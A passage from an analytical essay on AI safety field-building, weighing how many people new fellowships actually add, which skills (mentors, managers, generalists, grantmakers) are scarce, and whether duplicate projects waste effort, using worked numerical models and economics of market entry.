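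Mowshowitz's own experience gives a different picture of AI safety as a whole. He recommended grants for the Survival and Flourishing Fund in 2021, 2024 and 2025. In the first round he struggled to find applications worth supporting. In the second there were plenty, and in the third there were even more, many from organisations that were outgrowing what the fund could give them. The room for more funding therefore seems to have grown along with the field, whereas one would expect it to have shrunk if new organisations had only been dividing up a fixed set of opportunities.

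However, we can learn little about fellowships from his account. He gave talent development low priority in 2025, partly because he expected other funders to support it, and he had too little time to investigate every promising application seriously. He also warns that when an opportunity looks good to any donor but still lacks money, other donors may have seen it and decided against it. So a long list of attractive applications could overstate how many deserve funding.

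An organisation may lack money only because no grantmaker has had time to consider it. In a 2023 reply to Hobbhahn's post, Ajeya Cotra said she was the only person at Open Philanthropy who worked primarily on grants for technical research. She had put off inviting open applications because she could not have kept up with them. A new research group's lack of funding at that time was therefore poor evidence that the group was weak.

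### How many people would one more fellowship add?

Suppose the planner's fellowship trains 30 people, 18 of whom gave up places at other programmes to join. Those programmes refill half of the 18 places with people who would otherwise have had no place. Her fellowship adds 12 people directly and 9 through the refilled places, so 21 more people receive training, compared with the 30 in her records.

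If n is the number of people she trains, d the number who had places elsewhere and r the share of vacated places that other programmes refill, then

people added = n − d(1 − r).

With her numbers, this is 30 − 18 × 0.5 = 21. What she gets for her $1.2 million depends heavily on the refill rate.

| Vacated places refilled | People added | Cost per person added |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12 | $100,000 |
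| Half | 21 | About $57,000 |
| All | 30 | $40,000 |

A new programme can be worthwhile even if it overlaps with existing ones. If other fellowships have long waiting lists of good applicants, they will refill nearly every place, and the planner will add almost 30 people to the field even though 18 of her participants had other offers. If those fellowships would rather leave places empty than accept weaker applicants, she will add little more than the 12 who had no other offer. Her programme's effect therefore depends partly on the applicants whom other programmes narrowly reject, even if none of them applies to hers.

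The refill rate also depends on timing, since a programme is more likely to replace someone who withdraws two months before the start than someone who withdraws two days before. If the replacement gives up a place at another programme, that programme then has a vacancy to fill. The sum should count only the people at the end of each such chain who would otherwise have gone without training.

After her first cohort, the planner can estimate both numbers by asking each fellow which offers they turned down, and then asking those programmes whether they filled the places. She should not count the 21 as 21 new researchers, because some won't find a job in AI safety and others would have found one without any fellowship.

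### Following people on both sides of the cut-off

Thomas-Walters proposes measuring how much difference a place on a programme makes by comparing applicants just above and just below the admission cut-off. The two groups should be very similar, except that one got in. If that group does much better later, the place is probably the reason. Economists call this a regression discontinuity design, and others have used versions of it to study early-career research grants and a start-up accelerator.

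Fellowships could begin with past cohorts, taking the old application scores and checking public sources such as LinkedIn to see which applicants were working full-time on AI safety 18 months after the decision. This would require no surveys and no changes to current cohorts. The programmes would need applicants' consent or another legal basis for using their data this way, and they should publish their definition of success before anyone looks at the results.

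Suppose that 60% of the people just above the cut-off work in AI safety after 18 months, compared with 45% of those just below. Getting a place raised a person's chance of working in the field by 15 percentage points, so thirty such places would add between four and five people. A programme that reported only its 60% placement rate would appear to have added 18.

If the difference between applicants just above and just below the cut-off were close to zero, that would be strong evidence that this kind of programme is well supplied at the margin. It would not show that fellowships in general are useless, because many applicants just below the cut-off might have entered the field through a different fellowship. It also would not show how much the programme helped its best participants, who were well above the cut-off.

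The main practical difficulty is sample size. Researchers would need about 170 people on each side, by the standard formula, to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 60% and 45%. A fellowship that contributed ten people on each side from every cohort would need 17 cohorts. Thomas-Walters therefore recommends pooling data from several programmes, though the programmes would first have to agree on what to measure.

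MATS would be harder to include because each mentor ranks applicants separately in the final stage. In 2026 it did use a common score to decide which applicants for its largest research track reached that stage, so it could compare applicants on either side of the cutoff. But only about one finalist in five received an offer, so the comparison would measure the effect of reaching the final stage, which is much smaller than the effect of getting a place.

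A few commenters suggested a lottery among the best applicants, which would give clearer evidence. Kidd objected that advanced AI may be only a few years away, so MATS can't risk weakening a cohort, and that volunteer mentors would not accept fellows they hadn't chosen. He added that the programme's most important results take 6 to 18 months to appear. Thomas-Walters replied that her design requires no lottery and leaves mentors free to choose their fellows. For cohorts that finished two years ago, those results should also have appeared by now.

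Kidd also said that MATS mainly tries to get people into AI safety careers sooner, and does not expect that all of them would have stayed out of the field without it. Comparing near-misses could also test this, by measuring how long each group took to find a first job. In MATS's earlier survey, 10% of alumni said the programme had brought a publication forward by more than six months, and 14% said by one to six months. These are alumni's guesses about what would have happened without MATS, which a comparison group could check.

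Large funders may know more than they have published. According to Kidd, Coefficient Giving has investigated MATS internally several times, in detail. Bergal cites her team's larger surveys as evidence that past field-building strongly influenced people who now work on AI safety. But a survey of people in the field misses those who left after a rejection. ML4Good published its own impact assessment in response to the audit and aims to add a comparison group for its next cohort.

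Even a perfect study of applicants would not show whom employers would have hired otherwise, and a fellow who gets a job adds less to the field if someone equally good would have taken it. Thomas-Walters suggests asking hiring managers, when they make an offer, who the other finalists were and what they would have done if the successful candidate had not applied. If most could name an equally good runner-up, another research fellowship would mainly change who gets the jobs. But if they would have left the post empty, nearly every additional fellow they hired would be a gain for the field.

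## Which people and skills are still in short supply?

Some AI safety jobs go unfilled, usually despite having applicants. *AI safety's biggest talent gap isn't researchers*, a 2026 post announcing a new programme by Kairos and Constellation, reports that research jobs often attract dozens of qualified people. Other jobs, such as running programmes or managing staff, often get hundreds of applications but only zero to five from people who meet the core requirements. The field can therefore have plenty of people in one kind of work or at one career stage and too few in another.

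### The scarcest input

Suppose 600 suitable people want research training, and the field has 100 mentors who can each supervise four of them. The number of people it can train is the smaller of the number of applicants and the number of places with a mentor:

people trained = min(applicants, 4 × mentors).

| Change | Applicants | Mentors | People trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 600 | 100 | 400 |
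| 200 more applicants | 800 | 100 | 400 |
| A new programme that borrows the same mentors | 600 | 100 | 400 |
| Ten new mentors | 600 | 110 | 440 |
| Sixty new mentors | 600 | 160 | 600 |

More applicants don't increase the number of people who get a place, and neither does a new programme that borrows its mentors. Ten new mentors make room for 40 more people. Once there are 150 mentors, every applicant has a place, and further mentors make no difference until more people apply.

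Someone once asked a MATS organiser about starting a competitor at MIT. The organiser said only one of the two could survive, because only about 15 people could do that kind of mentoring. But MATS made 120 offers for its summer 2026 cohort, and about 20 research fellowships now exist. Either many more people can now mentor, or programmes now accept mentors the organiser would have turned down.

The same reasoning applies to jobs. Suppose the 400 trainees look for work in a field with 50 research managers, who can each take on five newcomers a year. Employers will hire 250 of the trainees. Ten more mentors would raise the number of trainees to 440 without adding any hires, while one more research manager would add five.

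A mentor with four fellows can take a fifth, but the other four will learn somewhat less. Suppose each fellow gains 1 unit of skill when a mentor has four, 0.9 when she has five and 0.7 when she has six. The total gain is 4 units with four fellows, 4.5 with five and 4.2 with six, so five is the best number in this example.

Trainees can also become mentors. If one in ten starts mentoring three years after training, the 400 people trained in the first year will add 40 mentors in the fourth, and the next 400 will add another 40 in the fifth. If nobody leaves, the field will then have 180 mentors, enough for 720 trainees, and will be short of applicants rather than mentors. A fellowship for juniors can relieve a shortage of mentors if its graduates find work that gives them experience. But someone who expects the decisive years for AI to come before these graduates can mentor would do better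 to look for people who can already supervise.

### Senior researchers and research managers

In the last quarter of 2025, John Teichman interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders for MATS. He found that a shortage of senior people who can supervise others is a major bottleneck for technical organisations, even when they have money to hire. Many therefore want recruits who can work almost independently from the start, and promising juniors struggle to get in.

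These employers can tolerate few hiring mistakes, so they rely heavily on having worked with a candidate or on a recommendation from someone they trust. Some told Teichman that three-month fellowships are often too short to show whether someone can do research independently or does well only under close supervision. Others wanted four-week work trials, which would let them screen four to five times as many people but would produce less research. Mentors could also make hiring less uncertain by filling in a standard evaluation for each fellow, which would cost far less than another fellowship.

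More supervisors would not remove every obstacle. Some large organisations had enough supervisors to grow but could not get internal approval for more posts. AI companies also rely heavily on their existing engineers to build safety methods into products, which takes years of industry experience.

Research managers could help the field make better use of the senior researchers it already has. They help researchers plan projects and solve problems, so they need some familiarity with the research but don't have to be great researchers. 80,000 Hours' *The most overlooked roles in AI safety* (2026), which draws on a conversation with Kidd, suggests that project managers and executive coaches can do the job well. It attributes the shortage partly to the fact that people who care about AI safety usually want to do research, not manage it. If one manager took over enough of five mentors' routine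 work for each to supervise six fellows well instead of four, there would be room for ten more fellows.

The need for managers also depends on the size of organisations. *Talent needs of technical AI safety teams*, which MATS published in 2024 based on 31 interviews, found that organisations with fewer than ten staff mainly wanted "Iterators", who run experiments within an established line of research. Growing organisations with 10 to 30 staff prioritised both Iterators and "Amplifiers", who are managers and communicators. A field made up of growing organisations can therefore run short of managers even if it had enough when they were small. On the podcast Into AI Safety, Kidd called recruiting Amplifiers the low-hanging fruit of field-building.

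MATS could benefit from these findings, because employers who need to observe candidates for longer also need fellowships. But MATS mostly trains junior researchers, so its report that employers struggle to absorb them is more credible than a claim that the field needs more of them would be. Teichman describes his report as a synthesis of impressions, not a quantitative study. When a reader asked how well the 2024 findings had held up, he said nobody had formally assessed this, though he thought they were broadly right.

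There are also experienced people outside the field. *New talent is coming to AI safety* draws on interviews with 13 people who had worked for an average of 15 years in areas such as law, technology and operations. They described entering AI safety as their most complicated career change. It's unclear from the interviews how many of them employers should have hired, but their accounts suggest that the shortage exists partly because the field is hard to enter.

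### Operations staff and other generalists

In AI safety, "generalists" are people who run programmes, recruit, manage projects or support an organisation's leaders. Kairos and Constellation say the shortage of generalists is the tightest constraint on the field, though they do not firmly claim that generalists matter more than researchers. They base this on two years of running training programmes, their own hiring, and conversations with about 30 senior leaders over six months. They call their account of job applications anecdotal and do not name the employers.

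Organisations can usually fill operations roles in accounting, law and human resources with people who know little about AI safety. Programme managers also do operations work, but they need to know the field because they have to decide which people and projects are promising. For senior posts, employers often have to choose between committed people with little experience and experienced people with little commitment to AI safety.

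The imbalance in training is weaker evidence of a shortage than it appears, because there are also far fewer jobs outside research. Roughly 300 fellows are outside research and 2,000 to 2,500 are in it, while according to the post there are a few hundred non-research staff and a few thousand researchers. If those staff numbers are 300 and 3,000, there is about one trainee per existing job outside research, compared with 0.7 to 0.8 in research.

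However, the 300 include journalists, founders and policy fellows, who may not want to run programmes. Kairos and Constellation estimate that only five to ten people a year get jobs as field-building generalists through existing training. If 5% of 300 non-research staff left each year, employers would need 15 replacements a year before they could grow.

One critic, who had repeatedly applied for research fellowships without success, argues that they select the wrong people for jobs in management and advocacy. Fellowships choose applicants for their research ability, so those who later become managers are probably better at research than at management, while people who would have been excellent managers never get in.

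Someone with long experience of hiring disagreed, saying he would prefer a researcher who had become a manager to a manager with a business degree and no research background. He could teach the researcher to manage people, but could not give the other candidate enough technical understanding to set priorities. The critic said this had changed his mind. The objection applies most to people who lead research teams and less to those who organise events or recruit staff. 80,000 Hours thinks that someone who has managed and grown a team of more than 30 could make a big difference at a leading safety organisation even without much direct experience of AI.

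### The Generator Residency

Kairos and Constellation started the Generator Residency in response to this shortage. It ran in Berkeley from June 15 to August 28, 2026, and paid residents $6,000 a month plus housing and travel. Residents were to spend the first few weeks developing project ideas, then carry them out with a budget and advice from experienced generalists. The organisers also interviewed dozens of people in the field about useful work that nobody had time to do, according to *Concrete generalist projects in AI safety and how to do them*.

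*What 27 AI safety generalists are building this summer* describes the projects of the 27 residents in the first cohort. Some of these projects address shortages directly. Joe Hajj interviewed more than ten managers in AI safety, found that new managers typically get no training, and began testing workshops for them. Bryan Sukidi built Talent Commons, a directory where programmes can share data about consenting applicants so that employers can find people whom others have already assessed. Two residents organised a workshop for experienced professionals considering a move into the field, and a few gained practice as chiefs of staff, a job that employers struggle to fill.

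That account appeared before the residency ended and contains no job figures. The organisers hope that most residents who want a full-time post at an impactful organisation will have one within 12 months, so they can't fully judge the result until August 2027. Some residents might have found such posts without the residency.

Demand for places in the residency was high. *On revolutionary love in AI safety* (2026) describes a BlueDot panel in May about the need for generalists, where some people whom the residency had just rejected grew frustrated with what they were hearing. The shortage could still be real, since these applicants may have lacked skills that employers need. But telling people that the field urgently needs them does little good if nobody will train or hire them.

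Other organisers have begun to fill the gap. Gen Stream is an early-stage programme for generalists in London, MATS has a track for founders and field-builders, and SPAR has added a category for generalists. One Generator resident spent part of the summer finding mentors for the SPAR category. If experienced generalists are hard to find, the new programmes could soon compete for mentors, as research fellowships do.

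### Policy staff and security specialists

The employers Teichman interviewed said the main gap among candidates for AI governance jobs was knowledge of policy combined with direct experience of government. Many candidates with strong technical skills don't know which agencies exist, how Congress differs from the executive branch, or how officials make policy. People learn much of this through mentors and internships, so a reading course is a poor substitute.

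Many of these jobs are in Washington or Brussels, and some require a particular citizenship, a security clearance or a law or policy degree. A large pool of applicants worldwide may therefore contain few people a given employer can hire. Some governance fellowships have had unfilled places, which suggests they may be short of suitable applicants rather than mentors. Two Generator residents organised an eight-day programme in Washington to help 15 technical specialists explore policy careers. The programme could add suitable applicants, though it can't replace a year's experience in government.

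The evidence on policy jobs is limited. Teichman conducted fewer interviews about governance than about technical research, and few governance employers have published recent information about the people they need. A new programme should have particular employers in mind before it recruits anyone.

Information security specialists protect AI companies' models and systems from theft and attack. An analysis of 80,000 Hours' job board found that nearly half of the listed posts at AI companies required information security skills. This figure measures demand, but not how long posts stay empty or how many qualified people apply. AI companies can also recruit from a large security profession and pay well. The shortage may be worse at regulators and charities, which also need this expertise but usually pay less.

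Few AI safety programmes train people for security work, and new AI systems could change what that training should cover. Anthropic's Mythos Preview can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser, according to Luke Muehlhauser, a managing director at Coefficient Giving. Defenders may need more staff to deal with these flaws, or they may use similar systems to do work that junior specialists do now, so a programme that taught only routine flaw-finding would be a risky investment.

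### Grantmakers

In March 2026, a former Coefficient Giving grantmaker estimated that 30 to 60 people worldwide were investigating and recommending AI safety grants. Counting programme leaders, advisers and similar staff brought the total to 70 to 90. He spent about 20 minutes on the estimate and called it low-confidence.

AI safety funders' budgets are growing quickly. Coefficient alone gave more than $400 million to AI safety in 2025 and plans to spend more than $1 billion in 2026, according to 80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking for AI safety*. The article says several funders are worried about finding enough staff and that the field will need dozens more grantmakers. 80,000 Hours discloses that Coefficient is its main funder and the author's former employer, so its view is not fully independent.

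Muehlhauser gives more direct evidence in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a recruiting post from May 2026. He reports that Coefficient routinely hires fewer people than it planned and extended its latest deadline because too few people had applied. A new grantmaker would probably direct more than $30 million in her first year. Without her, he says, that money would usually be granted a year later. Failing to hire her therefore mainly delays grants, which matters most if the next year is especially important or if founders will take other jobs while they wait.

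The writer Scott Alexander, who has sometimes evaluated grants for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, questioned this in the comments. He named five organisations that he thought could each use another $10 million. The fund hires temporary grantmakers, who investigate for a month or two and then direct millions of dollars. Alexander asked why, if that works, Coefficient should have to wait to spend its money.

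Muehlhauser answered that an organisation with a funding gap may want money from other donors, may fall below Coefficient's standard for extra spending, or may be waiting for a review. He also expected new staff to spend much of their time finding neglected problems and recruiting founders to work on them, which takes longer than judging applications. Founders may also be scarce, and people disagree about how strongly to encourage more of them. His answer explains why more money would not immediately solve the problem, but Alexander's suggestion could still help with organisations that only need a quick review.

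Alexander also recalled hearing that Coefficient needed people with six or more years of experience. Muehlhauser disagreed, pointing to four people his team had hired early in their careers who had gone on to direct large sums. But he added that Coefficient can take on only so many beginners before it needs more experienced managers, so part of its shortage of grantmakers comes from a shortage of managers.

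A funder can add grantmakers quickly once it has people to train them. Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors, went from four grantmakers to ten in a year, and Coefficient's technical safety team tripled over the same period. Growth may be harder to sustain if each new manager has to supervise several inexperienced people.

### Why hundreds of applicants may not be enough

Suppose 400 people apply for a job running a fellowship. One in ten is capable enough, one in four cares enough about AI safety, and one in five knows the field well enough. If these qualities are independent, only two applicants will have all three (400 × 1/10 × 1/4 × 1/5). If both take other jobs, the search will fail despite the 400 applications.

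A shortage depends partly on what employers are willing to teach. For example, an employer that requires knowledge of the field might have two qualified applicants, but would have ten if it were willing to teach capable and committed people. Somebody experienced has to do the teaching, though, and small organisations may have nobody with the time.

There is also no agreed standard for a suitable generalist. One commenter on the post *AI safety is maturing* asked another what knowledge a generalist needs, and whether operations staff need as much of it as research managers. Employers could help by publishing how many applicants narrowly missed their standard and why. If most lacked knowledge of AI safety, a short course followed by supervised work might make them employable, but a course would probably do little for applicants who lacked judgement or management experience.

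Many of the people who report shortages also run training programmes or need staff themselves. Kairos, for example, doubled in size in six months, planned to double again in the next six, and was hiring for ten roles. It therefore knows from experience how hard these jobs are to fill, but it also benefits when more people apply to its programmes and donors give more for training.

Salaries are another way to check claims of a shortage. If generalists are harder to find than researchers, we would expect employers to raise generalists' salaries, but technical jobs typically pay more than field-building jobs. There could still be a shortage, because charities may keep fixed pay scales and higher salaries can't quickly create people who know the field. Even so, an employer that says it urgently needs a programme manager should be able to say how much more it has offered and whether anyone suitable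 accepted.

### When AI does the junior work

AI systems that write code and run experiments could make experienced researchers even scarcer. The employers MATS interviewed expected to need fewer juniors for routine technical work within two to five years. Some teams at AI companies already had AI agents building entire features. Senior engineers used these agents far more effectively than junior engineers, who often accepted poor code that others later had to rewrite.

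Employers therefore expected to place more value on "research taste", the ability to choose promising questions and judge how much work they deserve. Most of the technical organisations expected their need for people who create new lines of research to grow within two years. 80,000 Hours likewise expects more demand for mid-career managers who can check AI output and coordinate teams of people and AI systems. These are forecasts, and when Teichman conducted his interviews, technical employers still strongly preferred Iterators, who can carry out experiments quickly.

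If employers stop hiring juniors for this work, fewer people will gain the experience to become mentors. In the earlier example, 400 trainees supplied 40 new mentors after three years. If only half found research work, and only they could become mentors, there would be 20. AI could also ease the shortage by answering fellows' routine questions, giving each mentor time for a fifth or sixth fellow. But a mentor who gets more research done by directing AI agents may prefer to take only two fellows. Before the planner promises thirty places, she should ask her mentors how many people they want to supervise now that they also work with AI agents.

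## When several groups start the same project, is the effort wasted?

At least four programmes, including the Generator Residency and the Founding & Field-Building track at MATS, have responded to the shortage of generalists. Whether the field needs all of them depends on how likely each is to fail and what each adds if the others succeed.

### Why projects arrive in bursts

Founders in a small field get their ideas from the same places. In *Startup studio*, BlueDot Impact describes trying to steer entrepreneurs towards "a shortlist of high-priority ideas", beginning with stockpiles of reusable respirators for a severe pandemic. Its staff interviewed more than 50 experts on the subject and knew of fewer than ten people working on it full-time. BlueDot promotes its *Incubator Week* by saying that "AI safety needs more founders". BlueDot also accepts applications at any time for seed grants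 of $20,000 to $200,000. A founder who finds an idea on a public list, with funding available, should expect other people to have found it too.

A founder usually can't see what other groups are planning, because months can pass between deciding to start a project and announcing it. During that time, founders write grant applications and approach mentors in private.

Suppose ten founders read about the same gap, and each independently has a 20% chance of starting a project to fill it. On average, two of them will. Any founder who starts has an 87% chance that at least one other founder does too, because the probability that all nine others stay out is 0.8⁹, or 13%. If each founder were more cautious and had a 10% chance of starting, the chance that a founder who started had a rival would fall to 61%, but the chance that nobody filled the gap would rise from 11% to 35%. So a founder who discovers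 a rival after starting has not necessarily chosen badly, since a field where founders rarely started the same project would leave many gaps open.

Shared lists make the bursts larger. Suppose two gaps are equally important, but only one appears on a well-known list. Each of ten founders has a 35% chance of starting a project on the listed gap and a 5% chance of starting one on the other. The expected number of projects is four, the same as if each founder had a 20% chance of starting one on each gap. But the listed gap gets 3.5 of them on average, and there is a 60% chance that nobody works on the other. A popular list can therefore lead to both more duplicate projects and more unfilled gaps.

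### What later attempts add

Suppose several groups each try to design the first good training programme for AI safety managers, and one success would be enough because others could copy it. If each project independently has a 30% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 51% with two projects (1 − 0.7²) and 66% with three.

But projects often fail for the same reason. There may be a 50% chance that the idea can't work for anyone, perhaps because experienced managers have no time to attend. If the idea can work, each project has a 60% chance of success. A single project still succeeds 30% of the time, but later ones now add much less to the chance that at least one succeeds.

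| Number of projects | Chance of a success if failures are independent | Added by the last project | Chance of a success if failures share a cause | Added by the last project |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30 points | 30% | 30 points |
| 2 | 51% | 21 points | 42% | 12 points |
| 3 | 66% | 15 points | 47% | 5 points |
| 5 | 83% | 7 points | 49% | 0.8 points |

At $1.2 million per project, the first attempt is worth funding if a success is worth at least $4 million. If the projects fail independently, the fifth is worth funding only if a success is worth at least about $17 million. With the shared cause of failure, a success would have to be worth at least about $156 million. Five groups with different ideas about how to train managers are closer to the independent case than five groups with the same syllabus.

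A funder could also wait for the first result before paying for a second attempt. In the shared-cause example, a failed first project lowers the second's chance of success from 30% to 17%, and a successful one makes the second unnecessary. Waiting saves money but may delay the second attempt by a year or more.

Founders who can't see each other's plans waste less effort than one might expect. If ten founders each have a 20% chance of starting a project, and each project has an independent 30% chance of success, there is a 46% chance that at least one succeeds. An organiser who arranged for exactly two projects would spend the same amount on average and raise that chance to 51%. In this example, not knowing each other's plans lowers the chance of success by five percentage points.

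These calculations assume that one success meets the whole need. But a second successful introductory course can be as valuable as the first if it teaches people the first would have missed.

### The argument over copying BlueDot

People who plan a local AI safety course often hear that they should send everyone to BlueDot instead. In 2025, a field-builder who had started out organising local groups called this one of the most harmful common ideas and said they had heard it even from grantmakers.

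A Hungarian group's online course took in people who had missed a deadline or whom BlueDot had rejected. BlueDot ran each of its longer courses only about every three months. According to figures from March 2025, it accepted 47% of applicants to its governance course and 28% of applicants to its alignment course. The field-builder and someone at BlueDot had both met promising people among those rejected. The person at BlueDot explained that good candidates sometimes wrote poor applications. Some got in on their third or fourth attempt.

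Local groups also train their organisers. BlueDot began as reading groups at Cambridge, ML4Good came out of a student group at France's École Normale Supérieure, and the Pivotal fellowship grew from a Swiss initiative. A shared office in Amsterdam helped the founders of the research organisation Timaeus start working together. The field-builder listed examples that came easily to mind, so they don't show how many local groups led to nothing.

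BlueDot Impact has grown a lot since then. It had about 2,500 course participants in 2024 and set a stretch goal of 10,000 for 2025. Its *About us* page now reports more than 10,000 people trained in total, a staff of 20, $71 million raised and $12.6 million awarded in grants. It moved to monthly courses in 2025 and plans to employ 50 people within 12 months.

Monthly courses mostly resolve the complaint about missed deadlines, but not the one about rejections. BlueDot Impact wrote in *Is the AGI strategy course right for you* (April 2026) that it rejects more than half of the applications to its main course. Its staff say they look for people who are already taking action, and that they have turned down applicants with impressive CVs who wrote three-word answers. A local course would add most if it could identify the good candidates among those rejected, though it is unknown how many there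 are.

A new group can also teach an existing course without repeating most of the work of writing one. Landes (2026) explains in *Running Versions of BlueDot Impact's Courses (2026)* that anyone may run an independent version without permission if they credit BlueDot and use a different name. They can use BlueDot's reading lists, exercises and facilitator training, and most of its software. Volunteers at another project, AIS Collab, had helped local groups teach about 400 people for little more than the price of a Zoom subscription, not counting the volunteers' time.

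One researcher objected that AI safety is mostly not a local problem, and that people would do more good by filling vacant roles than by repeating an existing course in another city. The researcher also doubted that a less polished course would win over newcomers. The field-builder replied that a young person invited by a friend may forgive an amateurish course, but an experienced professional would do better with BlueDot. Their positions overlapped, since the field-builder still thought most people should go to BlueDot unless they had a competent group nearby.

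Someone from BlueDot replied, largely agreeing with the field-builder. They called it a mistake to think "I shouldn't do X because Y is doing it", and said that a rival would push BlueDot to improve, as Puma did for Adidas and Lidl for Aldi. Their view deserves some weight because incumbents normally have reason to discourage competitors, although it is easy to welcome a rival that doesn't exist yet. BlueDot also lets possible rivals use its materials, which is better evidence of its sincerity.

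### What a second organisation can do for the first

*Healthy Competition*, an essay addressed to effective altruists, says that when their funding was scarcer, a second organisation with the same focus could have forced the first to close by taking its money. The author expects several benefits from having both once a field can support them.

Two research groups may develop different ways of thinking and notice each other's mistakes. People can also criticise an organisation more freely when it has a rival. If only one group works on a problem, a critic may worry that damaging its reputation would end the work. The author suggests that leaders who worry about their own integrity should encourage competitors, because rivals would still put pressure on them if they later became powerful.

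In the comments, one reader thought having a backup was among the greatest benefits of duplication, since the only provider of a service may be unable or unwilling to help someone who needs it. Another wanted a career service less selective than 80,000 Hours, whose coaching seemed hard to get without an impressive record. A third argued that an institute in the United States could recruit people who would never move to one in Britain.

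A backup's usefulness depends on why the first organisation might fail. If a course closes because its director leaves, a second course can take its students. If both courses depend on the same funder and that funder changes its priorities, both may close.

The field-builder from the BlueDot dispute made a similar case about MATS. An organiser planning a new AI safety fellowship did not want it to become a "knock-off MATS". The field-builder asked whether anyone who could instantly create a second MATS, as good as the first, would refuse. The organiser replied that new career services had succeeded by finding their own niches, such as helping people in mid-career. The field-builder thought twice as many career services would be good even without distinct niches, because existing organisations had failed to reach many talented people.

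Someone from MATS agreed that more such programmes would be welcome, and offered resources and accreditation to anyone who wanted to start a branch. Another participant was glad of imitations because people who didn't meet the bar at MATS could use them to prove their ability.

The thought experiment leaves out that a real second MATS would need mentors as good as those at the first, and that its graduates would need jobs. The field-builder did require that the copy be as good as MATS, or become so, and that funders have more money than they could easily give away. If MATS were short of money, it should normally get the next dollar before a younger imitator. The case for a copy is therefore strongest when money is plentiful and the copy can find its own mentors and applicants.

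### What duplication costs everyone else

New programmes that borrow mentors from old ones may not train any more people, and they also take up applicants' time. Suppose 1,000 people each spend five hours applying to a new fellowship with 30 places. That is 5,000 hours, about two and a half years of full-time work, or 167 hours per place, and none of it appears in the fellowship's budget. Most applicants would have spent some of that time on other applications anyway, and a common application form could save much of it.

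Funders face a similar problem with small grants. If a grantmaker spends $4,000 worth of time on a $20,000 grant and $20,000 worth on a $1 million grant, her time adds 20% to the cost of the first and 2% to the cost of the second, so the small project has to achieve about 18% more per dollar granted to be equally good value. One commenter in the BlueDot dispute pointed out that funders might therefore prefer expanding BlueDot to assessing ten local groups, even if the groups would use the money slightly better.

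Some services work best when everybody uses the same one. Suppose 200 employers and 1,000 candidates join a single directory. Any employer can find any candidate, so there are 200,000 possible matches. If half of each group uses a rival directory instead, there are only 100,000 possible matches, although the field now pays for two directories.

*Healthy Competition* accepts this argument for communication platforms, because otherwise people would have to check too many sites. Its author wants the operators of such platforms to meet a higher standard and to leave room for alternatives where possible. LessWrong, for example, lets other developers use its data, and they have built a second website for reading the same posts. The author also warns that a failed coordination project makes the next one harder. People who have filled in profiles for two abandoned directories may well ignore a third.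 The author advises founders not to choose a coordination project as their first major project.

Crowding can also change how people treat each other. Issawiki's *Is AI safety no longer a scenius?* (2021) quotes the physicist Michael Nielsen, who finds some competition motivating but dislikes it when "there's 17 people all trying to do exactly the same thing". He thinks people in an overcrowded field become more selfish and less willing to share, even if there is more money per person. His view rests on observation rather than measurement, but if he is right, a tenth fellowship could make the other nine less willing to share their application data.

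### Could wide recruitment create enemies?

In late 2025 two people with long experience of selecting applicants disagreed about the effects of recruiting widely. One, from MATS, wanted the field to encourage many more founders. He thought wider outreach need not lower the quality of research, because research funders and later-stage programmes could keep their standards high.

His critic had assessed many grant applications and expected this to fail. People who are encouraged to join a field and then can't get in may decide they were treated unfairly. Some will learn to imitate the signs of quality that selectors look for, and others may campaign for lower standards. The critic compared this with the pressure on elite universities to admit more students and give higher grades. Each badly planned programme could then make selection harder for all the others, including those that never recruited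 these people.

The person from MATS said that its bar had risen with every programme for four years and that he felt little pressure from rejected applicants, though he allowed that it might come later. The critic was not reassured, because scores would also rise if applicants learned to game the selection process. The critic suggested testing this by tracking the ratings each mentor gives over time. Higher ratings for later fellows from the same mentors would support MATS, while a rise in average ratings that came only from new mentors with different priorities would support the critic.

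The critic wanted new organisations to come from founders who had developed their own view of the problem, preferably in public writing. He feared that young founders without one would end up selling training tasks to AI companies, and that these tasks would mainly make AI systems more capable. The person from MATS knew of only two start-ups of roughly that kind with roots in AI safety, compared with about 150 organisations that promote AI safety. The critic expected many more such start-ups within a year or two, because the business had only recently become profitable, and offered to bet on it.

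A risk of harm matters more for later entrants because they add less to the chance of success. Suppose each project has a 5% chance of doing as much harm as a success would do good. If failures are independent, the fifth attempt in the table adds seven percentage points to the chance of success, which slightly outweighs the risk of harm before counting the project's cost. If failures share a cause, even the third attempt has slightly more expected harm than expected good.

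### Markets with too many firms

Economists have studied a related problem in ordinary markets. Mankiw and Whinston (1986), in *Free entry and social inefficiency*, compared the number of firms that choose to enter a market with the number that would be best for society. Each firm pays a set-up cost before it sells anything. If a newcomer takes customers from existing firms, those sales count towards its profit although society gains little from them. The newcomer's contribution is roughly

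value added = newcomer's profit − value of the output that existing firms give up.

A firm enters a market whenever it can make a profit, even if the loss from drawing sales away from existing firms is larger. This "business-stealing effect" leads to too many firms when they all sell the same product for more than it costs to make one more unit.

The excess can be large. In one simple version of the model, with a straight-line demand curve and firms that each choose how much to produce,

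(number that enter + 1)² = (best number + 1)³.

If three firms would be best, seven enter, since (7 + 1)² = (3 + 1)³. If five would be best, 13 enter, and if eight would be best, 26 do. Even with this many surplus firms, the market loses only 7.8%, 5.2% and 3.8% of its potential benefit, respectively, because the extra competition also lowers prices and raises output.

Waste is greater when total output can't grow. Mankiw and Whinston consider a market in which firms hold total output fixed, as a cartel would. One firm is then best, because each additional firm pays the set-up cost without adding to output. Fellowships that share a fixed group of mentors resemble this case.

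The result can reverse if customers value variety. A newcomer then creates benefits that it can't collect as profit, so too few firms may enter. For this reason, there could be too few fellowships in other languages, or for people who can't leave their jobs, even while there are too many standard research fellowships. The loss from having the wrong number of firms also disappears as set-up costs approach zero, provided that firms have less and less power over prices as their number grows. BlueDot's free curriculum lowers the set-up costs of introductory courses.

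Charity founders receive credit and grants rather than profits. If a funder rewards a fellowship for all 30 people it trains, including those who would have trained elsewhere, the funder creates the same incentive as business stealing does. Paying only for people who would not have trained otherwise can remove much of that incentive. A few large funders decide which field-building projects go ahead, so they can limit excess entry more easily than anyone can in an open market. But they know much less than the planner in the model about what each entrant would achieve.

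### What happens to the team that comes second

Structural biologists work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and other large molecules, and several teams often study the same molecule in secret. Before publishing, they must upload their results to the Protein Data Bank, which usually keeps the results hidden for two to six months. This lets researchers identify teams that finished the same project independently.

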